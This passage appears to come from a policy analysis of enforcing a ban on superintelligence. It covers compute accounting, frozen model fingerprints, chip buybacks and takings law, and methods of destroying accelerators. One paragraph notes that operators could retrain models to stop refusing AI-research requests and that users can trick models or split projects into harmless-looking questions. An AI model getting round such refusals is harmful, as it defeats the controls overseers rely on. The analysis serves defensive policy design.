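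A ban would make some of these secrets less valuable, because a company couldn't use a better training method above the limits and could use only approved techniques just below them. This reasoning doesn't apply to the patient records a hospital submits or the satellite images an army submits. These owners would probably stay below 10^22 FLOP or ask for the lighter checks the draft allows at sensitive sites.

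Reruns raise a similar problem, because the inspector's machine needs the user's question, which may concern an illness or a lawsuit. The parties could jointly build a machine, seal it inside the data centre, and have it report only whether the answers match. They would have to trust the seal, but they would not have to let each other read the questions.

The sensors are a less obvious danger. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered a model's design and parameters, or even users' text, from physical signals and similar clues. A probe that takes ten million readings a second might therefore be useful to spies as well as inspectors. They found that detection worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, so an agreement could cap the sampling rate. Engineers would first have to test whether the cap also prevents spying.

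### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between inference and training less clear. A model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a piece of code, and another program scores them. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same computation as answering customers.

Generating a token (a word or part of one) takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If a developer generates ten attempts for each one it learns from, it uses 20 FLOP per parameter on generation for every 6 on learning, so 77 per cent of the computation looks like inference. Generation can also take a large share of the time even if the developer learns from every attempt, because chips generate text inefficiently. If they reach 10 per cent of their top speed in generation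 and 40 per cent in learning, generation takes 57 per cent of the time.

The draft counts reinforcement learning as training but doesn't specify whether the computation used for the model's attempts counts towards the limits. If it doesn't, a developer in the first example could stay within the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP while using 4.3 × 10^23 in all. The treaty should count every operation that produces material for training.

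That rule is hard to enforce when generation and training happen in different buildings. A declared facility could generate the attempts as ordinary inference, and someone could carry the text to an exempt cluster of 16 H100s and train the model there. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so such a cluster could fully train a model with about 80 billion parameters, but not one with a trillion. Training only a small add-on would need much less memory.

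Inspectors could interrupt this cycle by allowing declared facilities to run only models whose parameters never change. They would record a fingerprint of each approved model, a short number calculated from all its parameters that changes if any parameter does. Rerunning work on the approved copy would expose an operator who had secretly substituted an improved version. The developer could complete one round of learning but couldn't use the new model at a declared facility to generate better attempts for the next round.

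The list of approved models could be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could no longer update their chatbots whenever they liked, and even fixing a dangerous error would require a new fingerprint.

### Models that do AI research

Freezing an approved model's parameters doesn't help if the model can design a better one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. This made their task easier, because checking that nobody is training a new model is much simpler than checking how people use an existing one. They warned that if models could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well.

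Two company reports from September 2026 weaken the basis for that judgement. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

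Both companies were measuring their own products. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The reports don't show that models can produce superintelligence unaided. But they make it hard to keep assuming that inference is harmless, and anyone designing a ban has to plan for the possibility that the companies are right.

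New ideas also need testing, and the ban would restrict the large training runs that show whether a method works at scale. The draft is less strict about small runs. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of just under 10^22 FLOP in less than two minutes, and could do about 850 of them a day without needing approval. The draft treats a large automated search over many versions of a model as one run, but an operator could present the experiments as unrelated. The draft's separate ban on research into better training methods would make such a programme illegal, but it would be hard to detect. A monthly cap on each site's total unapproved training would be a simple improvement.

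Controlling the research itself would require monitoring what people ask the models. Some companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this screening is. Barnett and colleagues suggest instructing models to refuse research that would speed up AI, and see no technical obstacle to giving that instruction. An operator could retrain a model to stop refusing, but the altered model would no longer match its fingerprint. Users are harder to stop because they can trick current models into answering and split a research project into questions that look harmless.

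### What a permanent ban could allow

The most permissive option is to let owners run any existing model. This would preserve most of the accelerators' economic value and give other countries a reason to join. The MIRI draft agreement is close to this option, which was defensible for the models of August 2025. But models become more capable each year without a ban, so the same rule becomes riskier the later it takes effect.

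Allowing only narrow uses, such as medical imaging, driving and choosing advertisements, would remove most of the danger that permitted models do AI research. It would not make inspection much cheaper, because a chip used to analyze scans can train a language model just as well as one used to run a chatbot. Owners would lose their most profitable customers and would still have to be inspected.

Requiring the accelerators to stay switched off would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors could confirm that the chips draw no power without seeing anyone's code or questions. But the owners would pay to guard machines that earned nothing, and hospitals would lose useful tools.

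A permanent ban leaves time to start with strict rules and relax them later. At first, the accelerators could run only narrow systems and older general-purpose models that contribute little to AI research in independent tests. The newest models would stay off until someone showed either that they can't do such research or that inspectors can detect it. By their makers' own accounts, the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models would not meet the first condition. It would be hard to win support for keeping the newest models off, because customers want them most.

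The approved list would also need regular review. People learn to get more out of an unchanged model by giving it better instructions, better tools or more computing time for each answer, and none of these counts as training under the draft. A model that seems harmless when the ban begins might therefore be able to do competent research ten years later. Officials would then need the power to remove it from the list, even if thousands of companies depended on it.

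Removal would have little effect on models whose parameters are already public, because anyone could keep running them on the small clusters that the ban exempts. The declared facilities would matter mainly for scale, since an exempt cluster might run a few dozen automated researchers at a time, while a large data centre could run hundreds of thousands.

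## Buybacks and compensation for owners

The fewer workloads a ban permits, the less an accelerator earns and the more compensation its owner will demand. A government can buy the chips, pay owners to keep them idle, or forbid them and pay nothing. Buying them is usually called a "buyback", a term from gun control that is slightly misleading because the government never owned the goods.

| Arrangement | Can the owner refuse? | Who owns the chip afterwards | What the owner receives |
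|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary purchase | yes | the government | an advertised or negotiated price |
| Compulsory purchase | no | the government | a price set by law or by a court |
| Payment for storage | depends on the scheme | the present owner | rent, running costs or cheap electricity |
| Prohibition without payment | no | usually the present owner | nothing |

The MIRI draft agreement leaves the choice to each country. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright and place them in monitored facilities, or let owners keep control of chips housed there. The chips would stay in use under either option. They expect such programmes to account for much of the consolidation, but propose no prices. David Krueger, who wants to dismantle the hardware, would have governments buy out the companies involved and buy back chips that nobody has accounted for.

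Paying owners to store their chips makes more sense under a temporary halt than under a permanent ban. If a chip would have earned $8,000 a year after costs and the government replaces that income, three years of storage would cost $24,000, more than buying the same computing capacity new.

### When American law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers challenged a rule that made them hand part of their crop to a government reserve. The Supreme Court ruled that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land, so an order to surrender accelerators would almost certainly require payment. The court also held that the government couldn't make growers give up raisins without payment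 as a condition of selling the rest. By the same reasoning, it probably couldn't demand free chips in return for a licence to run a data centre.

If a ban stops owners from using their chips but lets them keep them, an American government might not have to pay compensation. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, mainly so that their workers would move to mining copper and other metals that the military needed. The owners kept their mines and could maintain them, but they had to file an itemised list of their machinery and needed permission to sell it, much as chip owners would under a register and a freeze on transfers. The court decided that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. It had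 earlier ruled in favour of a coal company whose mine the government seized and operated in 1943 to prevent a strike, so the government might have to pay chip owners if it ran their machines itself.

The gold-mine case is a weaker precedent for a permanent ban than for a wartime order. The gold was still in the ground when the order ended in 1945, whereas a chip that may never run again has lost nearly all its value. Even so, Justice Harlan's dissent in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* treated the closure as a temporary taking. An older case favours the government. When Kansas banned beer in 1881, Peter Mugler's brewery fell in value from $10,000 to $2,500, and the Supreme Court ruled that the state owed him nothing.

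Recent lawsuits over bump stocks, which make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun, have left the law less settled. In 2018 the federal government gave owners 90 days to destroy the devices or hand them in, without payment. An appeals court upheld this in 2021 because federal law on machine guns had already limited what people could own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021). No such law limits the ownership of AI chips, so a government that banned them couldn't use this reasoning. One judge relied instead on the government's general power to protect the public, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions orders October 1 2021* (2021). His reasoning could apply to chips if a court accepted that they were dangerous.

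The Supreme Court struck down the bump stock rule in 2024, and manufacturers renewed their claims. In June 2026 the Court of Federal Claims let a claim over 85,000 destroyed bump stocks go forward, according to *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026). The judge allowed the owners to seek the cost of destroying the devices and the value of the patents, which the rule had made worthless. The ruling is preliminary, and the owners may still lose. If it stands, a government that ordered companies to destroy their own chips could owe them for the chips, the work of destroying them and possibly the patents on the designs.

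When a regulation is not an outright taking, American courts weigh its economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Chip owners would have a strong case on economic impact, and the government would point to the danger it was trying to avert. An owner's reasonable expectations would depend on when they bought the chips. Someone who bought them in 2023 could hardly have foreseen a ban, but someone who bought them after Congress received a bill to ban superintelligence had some warning.

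### China and the European Union

China's constitution lets the state expropriate private property in the public interest and requires it to pay compensation. Under the Civil Code, this compensation must be "fair and reasonable" for movable goods as well as land. But Chinese courts can't strike down a statute as unconstitutional, so owners would have to accept whatever the legislation offered. Beijing could also transfer chips between state-owned companies, such as the large telecoms operators, without a real purchase.

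The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when the state deprives someone of property, but lets the state regulate the use of property in the general interest. European human-rights law also allows payment below market value if the public purpose is important enough. When Britain banned handguns in 1997, it paid dealers for their guns but not for the business they lost, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a dealer's complaint about this. A European cloud company might therefore receive compensation for its chips but not for lost business.

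These differences could move chips across borders. If the American buyback paid $30,000 for a chip and another country's paid $5,000, dealers would carry chips to the United States. That would bring them into custody, but American taxpayers would pay for other countries' hardware.

### What the chips would cost

If a ban begins at the end of 2026 and a government buys one million H100e, the price depends on how the government values them.

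- **Replacement price.** An H100 cost about $30,000 in mid-2025, so a million cost $30 billion. Newer chips provide the same capacity for less. At $43,000 for a B300, which equals about 2.5 H100s, a million H100e cost $17 billion.
- **Book value.** This is the purchase price minus depreciation. Assume that owners paid $17,000 per H100e and write it off in equal parts over six years. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the average unit of capacity is 1.1 years old and keeps 82 per cent of its price. A million H100e are then worth $14 billion.
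- **Lost income.** Assume that an H100 brings in the $12,000 a year in rent estimated earlier, that $8,000 of this remains after electricity and staff, that the chip would have earned this for four more years, and that a court discounts future income by 10 per cent a year. The loss is about $25,000 a chip, or $25 billion for a million.

OpenAI's spending is a rough check on the rental figure. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If its capacity quadrupled that year from 1.7 million H100e, it used about 3.7 million on average, at $13,600 each for the year.

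The next table scales these figures to a stock of 50 million H100e and compares them with spending on AI chips and data centres, rounded to $1 trillion a year.

| Basis | One million H100e | Whole stock | Equivalent in AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with H100s | $30 billion | $1.5 trillion | 18 months |
| Replacement with the newest chips | $17 billion | $850 billion | 10 months |
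| Book value | $14 billion | $700 billion | 8 months |
| Lost income | $25 billion | $1.3 trillion | 15 months |

The top row overstates the cost of the whole stock, because most of the stock is newer chips that cost less per H100e. All four rows leave out servers, cables, buildings and power contracts, which would also lose much of their value. American courts normally award market value at the time of the taking, and the ban itself would change that value. In land cases, they ignore price changes caused by the government's own project. If they extended this rule to chips, the government couldn't announce a ban, wait for prices to collapse and then pay the lower price.

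Even the smallest total, $700 billion, is as much as Congress authorised to rescue American banks in 2008. A month's delay would add more than 3 million H100e, or over $50 billion at $17,000 each.

A ban that allows inference could cost far less, because most owners would keep their chips and much of their income. If the government bought only the 1 per cent of capacity outside large data centres, it would pay $8.5 billion to $15 billion for 500,000 H100e. A one-time levy of $300 on each H100e still in service would raise about $15 billion. Owners would have little reason to call the levy unfair if the ban also closed the chip factories, because their chips would probably rise in value.

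### Lenders and tenants

Some of the money would have to go to lenders, because companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions against their chips. American law protects this kind of claim. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took over unfinished boats from a bankrupt builder, and unpaid suppliers could no longer enforce their claims on the materials. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the suppliers' property as well.

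Suppose a cloud company bought 10,000 H100s for $300 million and still owes $180 million on them. If the government pays $30,000 a chip, the lender recovers the whole loan and the company keeps $120 million. If it pays $14,000 a chip, the lender receives all $140 million and the company still owes $40 million. If it forbids the chips and pays nothing, the lender can seize only chips that nobody may use. The programme should pay the lender directly, because a failing company could spend the money before repaying its loan.

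The loans also rely on customers' contracts, and compensation may not cover those. During the First World War the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year. A customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sued, and in 1923 the Supreme Court awarded it nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position, since they rent most of their chips. A programme that pays owners per chip would give almost nothing to these two companies, which are among those with the most to lose, so they would have a strong reason to fight the ban.

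### Setting the price

A generous buyback price encourages owners to hand in hidden chips, but it also rewards people who buy chips before the ban. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and traders see a 30 per cent chance of a buyback at $45,000. If they can resell at cost when no buyback happens, they gain an average of $4,500 a chip, or $450 million on 100,000 chips. While the factories are open, the traders' orders also add new chips to the stock. The government can prevent this by refunding only the invoice price of any chip bought after the record date described earlier.

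A low buyback price encourages illegal sales. In the earlier example, unlicensed buyers pay $60,000 a chip and the authorities catch a quarter of sellers. Cutting the buyback price from $30,000 to the book value of $14,000 raises the penalty needed for deterrence from $120,000 to $184,000 a chip.

Paying the same amount for every chip would attract mostly old, slow ones. At $10,000 each, owners would surrender V100s from 2017, for which the government would be paying about $79,000 per H100e, but they would keep their B300s or sell them elsewhere. Paying by speed would be better, but it would undervalue some chips. At $17,000 per H100e, the owner of an H20 would get about $2,500, although Chinese distributors paid more than $10,000 for one in 2024 because its large memory suits inference. A price list by model would avoid both problems, but officials would have to revise it often.

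If the programme pays the full price for broken chips, owners will hand those in and keep the working ones, so technicians need to test each chip before the programme pays for it. Scher and colleagues suggest a reduced price for broken chips, which would also remove owners' incentive to hand them in first.

Krueger suggests paying people who hand over unaccounted-for chips, perhaps with a big mark-up. The mark-up is affordable because it applies to few chips. Paying $60,000 each for the missing 1 per cent of the stock would cost $30 billion, compared with $3 trillion for the whole stock. But the mark-up also gives honest owners a reason not to declare their chips. If declared chips fetch $17,000 and undeclared ones $60,000, an owner gains $43,000 a chip by not declaring. If an undeclared chip has a one-in-four chance of being found before its owner hands it over, the penalty would have to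 exceed $172,000 a chip to cancel that gain.

The government could reduce this problem by offering the mark-up only for chips that were already missing on the record date, such as smuggled ones. It could also lower the offer every month, since owners who expect a better offer will wait for it. Rewarding informants would also help, because the money would go to someone other than the person who hid the chips.

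### Firearm buybacks

Australia, New Zealand and Canada have all bought newly banned guns from their owners. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, and Australia's governments soon agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Owners had about a year to sell them to the authorities at listed prices. Australia's constitution allows the national parliament to acquire property only on "just terms". The government paid for the guns through a temporary increase in an income-tax levy.

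New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. In a buyback that ran from July to December, owners received 95 per cent of the listed price for a nearly new gun, 70 per cent for a used one and 25 per cent for one in poor condition.

Canada's programme has been slower. The government banned about 1,500 models in May 2020 and more in 2024 and 2025. According to a ministerial reply on openparliament.ca, it based its first price list on what businesses might have paid in 2020, using dealers' prices, guidebooks and auctions. The Government of Canada's *Payment of your claim* says businesses also received $250 a gun towards handling and the cost of storing stock they couldn't sell after the ban. Instead of handing guns in, they could have them deactivated and receive a flat fee for that work. For individual owners, officials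 set aside nearly $250 million for an estimated 136,000 guns, to be paid mainly first come, first served. Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026) reported these plans and said a pilot had collected 25 guns.

| Programme | Guns | Compensation | Estimated compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | about 640,000 surrendered | just over A$300 million | unknown; about a fifth of all civilian guns |
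| New Zealand, 2019 | about 60,000 surrendered | about NZ$120 million | from a quarter to nearly all |
| Canada, businesses | 74,073 claimed by June 2026 | C$96.1 million | unknown |
| Canada, individuals | 68,717 declared by the end of March 2026 | C$58.4 million listed by November 2026 | 14 to 51 per cent declared |

The Canadian counts and payments come from official disclosures reported in Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*. In June 2026, Public Safety Canada announced in *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* that owners had "declared, collected, or destroyed" more than 142,000 guns. That total combines guns in official hands with guns that people still had at home. According to Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, the government told parliament in November that it would publish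 the number collected only when the programme ended. Rebel News, which also published Gunn Reid's article, is a partisan outlet that opposes the programme, but it was reporting official figures.

Nobody can say how many owners complied, because nobody knows how many banned guns there were. Several Australian states had never registered ordinary rifles. New Zealand had registered only a small class of military-style weapons, and estimates of the number of newly banned guns ran from roughly 55,000 to 240,000. Canada had a register of ordinary rifles and shotguns, but parliament abolished it in 2012 and ordered most of its records destroyed. If the government's estimate of 136,000 privately owned banned guns is right, owners declared half of them. Mauser, in *Ottawa is spending billions to disarm law-abiding Canadians*, mentions estimates of up to 500,000, which would mean owners declared only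 one in seven. Mauser is a critic of the ban, and the higher figure supports his argument, but without a register nobody can refute it.

A government that bought chips before registering them would have the same problem. It could collect 400,000 H100e and still not know whether 5,000 or 500,000 remained.

Running a programme can also cost more than the compensation. Canada has budgeted C$742.5 million, of which up to C$248.6 million is for owners. The remaining C$494 million is about C$3,500 for each of the 142,000 guns. A similar cost per chip would add less than a tenth to the price of a B300, so a chip buyback could afford careful testing and record-keeping.

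### Where the comparison with guns fails

Guns belong to very many people, but five firms hold 71 per cent of AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Advertising a price and offering to collect the chips wouldn't persuade a firm like Microsoft to sell. A government would negotiate with each firm, or legislate and face each firm's lawyers. Gun buybacks are a better guide to dealing with universities, small cloud companies and dealers, which hold far less capacity but are harder to find.

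The number of owners who comply also matters less in a chip buyback than in a gun buyback. One gun kept by its owner can kill someone, whereas one H100 would take centuries to train a frontier model. The ban could still work if owners kept half of the chips held in small stocks, as long as they never brought them together. But one large firm that hid 1 per cent of its chips could do more harm than thousands of hobbyists who kept theirs.

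Guns last for decades, so Canada could use 2020 prices in its buyback for years without serious error. Chips lose value much faster, and a government that kept the same price list for six years would pay far more for old models than they were worth.

Delay is also more dangerous with chips than with guns. Canada's Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear a challenge to the 2020 gun ban, and the government extended its amnesty so that owners may keep their locked-up guns until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027. An owner who kept a thousand H100s for even two weeks could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and the five largest firms could afford to litigate for years. A government would therefore have to place the chips under inspection or switch them off before the courts settled the price.

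## Disabling and destroying accelerators

A government could switch chips off on the first day of a ban, but their owners could switch them on again just as quickly. Stronger measures range from applying seals to shredding the chips. The table lists these measures by how hard they are to undo, with rough estimates of how long that would take an owner who employs skilled technicians.

| Measure | What an inspector can confirm | What would restore the chip | Time needed |
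|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | the power meter shows no load | closing a circuit breaker | minutes to hours |
| Sealing in place | the seals are intact | breaking the seals | hours |
| Removing network parts | switches and cables are gone | replacement parts | days to weeks |
| Locking firmware | the chip refuses a test program | the key, or a flaw in the lock | minutes with the key; otherwise unknown |
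| Damaging the package | a hole runs through the processor | nothing, though some memory may be reusable | – |
| Shredding | the size and weight of the fragments | nothing | – |

### Measures that an owner can undo

An inspector can check that chips are off without touching them. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists suitable tools, including cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. A hall of 100,000 H100s draws about 125 MW when busy. A thousand of them running in secret would add 1.25 MW to a meter reading that should include little more than lights and pumps. Sixteen chips would add only 20 kW, which an operator could more easily explain away. Even a perfect meter would give little warning, because the whole hall, once restarted, could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

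Seals make a restart obvious but hardly delay it. To delay it longer, technicians have to remove parts and store them where the owner can't reach them. Network switches are a good choice because there are far fewer of them than chips. In a standard layout, 65,536 chips need 5,120 switches with 64 ports each, or one for about every 13 chips.

Technicians would also have to open the newest cabinets, because the 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 exchange data through switches inside the cabinet. Together the chips equal about 180 H100e, so one intact cabinet could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 65 days with no outside network. The larger weakness is that factories would go on making similar switches and cables for ordinary data centres. Unless governments also tracked sales of the fastest ones, an owner could rebuild the network within weeks.

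A firmware lock would restrict a chip through its firmware, the built-in software that starts the processor. Recent Nvidia chips accept only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia could in principle issue a version that blocks computation without a permit, but technicians would have to install it on every chip and stop owners from reinstalling an older version.

Nvidia's experience with a much simpler lock is discouraging. In February 2021 it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 mining software could get around similar limits on other cards. A state with its own chip laboratories would be better able to defeat a lock than the miners were.

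Some chips contain tiny fuses that can't be reset once blown, so an engineer could use them to lock a chip permanently. An inspector would see the chip fail its test but couldn't tell whether the manufacturer had left another way to unlock it. Drilling a hole through the chip avoids this problem.

### Which parts are worth saving

An accelerator's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, is the hardest part to replace, because very few factories can make one. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the die, and in recent Nvidia models they probably cost the manufacturer more than it does. The package joins the two with wiring much finer than a circuit board's. The board underneath supplies power and connects the chip to the rest of the server. Boards, fans and power supplies are comparatively easy to make.

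Destroying only the board would achieve little, because the processor and memory can be reused. Workshops in China already remove them from RTX 4090 gaming cards and solder them onto new boards with more memory. Data-centre packages are harder to take apart, but some of their memory might be recoverable. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a supply chain serving Chinese customers had attached memory stacks to cheap dummy chips with weak solder, so that the customers could detach them and get around export controls. Removing those stacks is much easier than salvaging memory from an H100, because the manufacturer had prepared them for removal.

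Salvage would become more attractive if a ban closed the factories, because old chips would then be the only source of spare dies and memory. A drill should therefore go through the die and every memory stack. It also has to do more than minor damage, because a manufacturer might be able to switch off the damaged parts of the die and use the rest. Nvidia already switches off 12 of the 144 blocks of arithmetic units on each H100, partly so that it can sell chips with small defects.

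### When a broken chip counts as destroyed

Under MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.), a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction. Nobody may destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell their parts without the technical body's express permission. The draft allows either physical destruction or making a chip permanently inoperable, but leaves the approved methods to an unwritten annex.

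The rule about broken chips is sensible, because a chip that fails to start may only need a new power regulator. The rule about oversight is needed because other states otherwise can't tell whether an owner shredded 5,000 chips or hid them and shredded old circuit boards instead.

Together the rules would create a lot of routine work. If 9 per cent of 35 million chips failed each year, the technical body would have to certify more than 3 million failed chips a year, or about 8,600 a day, even if the ban left every working chip in service. It would need permanent destruction sites in many countries, and dead chips would pile up at data centres until inspectors arrived.

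The salvage ban would also shorten the life of permitted machines. In the earlier example, spare parts from dead servers raised the share of the stock still working after ten years from 22 to 39 per cent. Whether a shorter life is a drawback or a benefit depends on how much a government values the permitted workloads. The technical body could reasonably allow the reuse of fans, power supplies and storage drives but require owners to destroy every package and the boards that carry them. Ordinary servers need fans and power supplies too, so a ban on salvaging those would do little to stop anyone from getting them.

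### How companies retire hardware now

An industry already destroys hardware for data-centre operators, but it deals mainly with storage drives. Drives keep customers' data when the power is off, so operators wipe or shred them, often on the premises. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, so the owner has no privacy reason to destroy the accelerator and usually resells it.

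A specialist recycling firm typically gives the owner a certificate listing the serial numbers of the equipment it has destroyed, but the certificate is reliable only if the firm's staff are. In 2020 Apple sued a Canadian recycler, GEEP, alleging that about 18 per cent of the more than 500,000 devices it had sent there for recycling were still active on mobile networks. GEEP blamed three employees. Apple could find the devices because they connected to those networks, but a stolen accelerator in a private data centre could not be detected that way. The draft's requirement that inspectors be present at the shredder is therefore justified for chips, although it goes well beyond normal commercial practice.

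Shredding standards would need to be adapted somewhat. The US National Security Agency wants solid-state drives reduced to pieces of 2 mm or less, because a larger fragment might still hold readable data. An accelerator's processor die only has to stop working, so breaking it into a few pieces is enough. The memory stacks are harder to destroy because each is only about a centimetre across and could in principle fall through a coarse shredder whole. A limit of about 5 mm would break up both the die and the stacks, and would let the shredders run faster than a 2 mm limit would.

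Waste would be a minor problem on a world scale. A server of eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, or 16 kg per chip, so scrapping 35 million chips with their servers would produce roughly 570,000 tonnes. The world discarded 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic goods in 2022, according to the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor*. Only about 22 per cent of that went through documented recycling, and the servers would add 4 per cent to the recycled amount. If owners kept the servers and handed over only the accelerator modules, at perhaps 2 kg each, the waste would be about 70,000 tonnes.

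### How long destruction would take

At a destruction site, a technician could first plug each module into a test bench, read its serial number and run a short calculation on it, to guard against dummies like those in the Super Micro case. An inspector would compare the markings on the package with the register, watch the module go into the shredder and check the fragments. Both sides would then sign, and the authority would delete the chip from the register.

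A dead chip can't report its serial number or run anything, so an owner trying to cheat would present fakes as dead chips. Inspectors would have to X-ray every chip presented as dead and compare the images with the manufacturer's records. They should also investigate any owner who reports far more dead chips than other owners with hardware of the same age.

Suppose removing, testing and recording a chip takes one technician ten minutes. A site that handles 5,000 chips a day then needs about 105 technicians working eight-hour shifts. The modules would weigh about 10 tonnes, which large shredders can process in a day, so the technicians' work would limit the pace more than the shredding. The next table applies this rate to a stock of 35 million chips, with 25 working days a month.

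| Sites | Technicians | Chips a day | A tenth of the stock | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 525 | 25,000 | 5.6 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| 20 | 2,100 | 100,000 | 1.4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 100 | 10,500 | 500,000 | 7 days | 1.4 months | 2.8 months |

The order in which sites destroy chips matters as much as the number of sites. The roughly 12 million chips sold in 2026 have about 60 per cent of the stock's capacity. Twenty sites could destroy that much capacity in under five months if they began with those chips, but would need more than eight months if they took chips in random order.

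Even at $100 per chip, including guards and transport, destroying the whole stock would cost $3.5 billion, less than 1 per cent of the lowest estimate for buying it.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap dozens of battleships and battlecruisers, the ships that then decided naval wars. The treaty listed the ships by name, so no country could secretly scrap an older one instead. The closest equivalent for chips would be a list of serial numbers.

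The Washington Naval Treaty took effect in August 1923 and divided the scrapping of warships into two stages. Within six months, crews had to make each ship unfit for war by removing its guns, its fire-control equipment, and either its side armour or its main engines, among other parts. Within eighteen months they had to finish the job, usually by sinking the ship or breaking it up. A ban could copy this sequence. Technicians might remove the network switches in the first weeks and shred the chips over the following year. Removing the switches would reduce the danger long before all the chips were destroyed.

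The signatories had no inspectors, but capital ships were too large to hide. The work went largely to plan. Japan sank its unfinished battleship *Tosa* in February 1925, eight days before the deadline, after firing shells at the hull to learn about armour. The results influenced Japan's later ship designs.

Each navy could also convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators had limited the number and tonnage of conversions, but they could not know how important carriers would become. Turning a training cluster into an inference service is a similar conversion, and it could become just as dangerous if the cluster runs models that do AI research.

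### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States to destroy 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, along with their launchers. The two countries had three years from June 1988, or eighteen months for the shorter-range types. They destroyed the missiles at twelve sites, according to *INF Elimination Inspections*. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) records that they destroyed the last shorter-range missile a month early. They destroyed the last remaining missile on 12 May 1991, about three weeks before the final deadline.

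The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* precisely defined crude methods of destruction. Crews could burn or blow up the rocket stages of most missiles and then crush what was left. They had to cut launchers in two away from assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the halves back together. An inspector from the other side confirmed the type and number of items beforehand, and both sides signed afterwards. The protocol also forbade measuring instruments on burning rocket stages, so that nobody could learn from the destruction as Japan had from *Tosa*.

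Roland Lajoie ran the American inspection agency, whose inspectors measured each Soviet missile, withdrew to a safe distance for the explosion and then went back to check that nothing was left. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie counted about 6,000 Soviet items that had to be destroyed this way, including launchers and canisters. The US Air Force drained its cruise missiles and sawed them in half, working around the clock and usually finishing each batch in a single weekend.

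The work stayed on schedule partly because the two governments owned the missiles and kept them at military bases, so they had no private owners to persuade or compensate. The quantities were also small, with the two countries together destroying an average of about two and a half missiles a day. Twenty chip sites would destroy 100,000 chips a day. Inspectors could not examine each chip as closely as Lajoie's teams examined an SS-20, so they would have to rely on cameras, automatic readers and random checks.

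The cost was modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated $55 million to $135 million for eliminations at American bases, or $65,000 to $160,000 per missile. Preparation mattered more than cost. *Arms Control* (1991), by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that a government should hire inspectors and linguists four to six months before such a treaty takes effect. It also recommended letting affected contractors comment on proposals about their property, which would matter far more for chips.

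The INF Treaty let each side remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988) reported that the US Air Force would reuse more than $550 million of equipment, including $114 million of missile parts for a similar cruise missile that the navy launched from ships and submarines. The two governments could accept this because they were banning a class of missiles, not nuclear weapons in general. A ban on superintelligence couldn't make the same concession for an accelerator's dies and memory, because those parts do the computing that the ban forbids.

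The treaty also did not cover missiles owned by third countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had short-range missiles. They destroyed these voluntarily between 1991 and 2002, without the treaty's inspectors. An agreement between the United States and China alone would similarly not cover the almost one-fifth of AI computing capacity that is in other countries.

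### Chemical weapons

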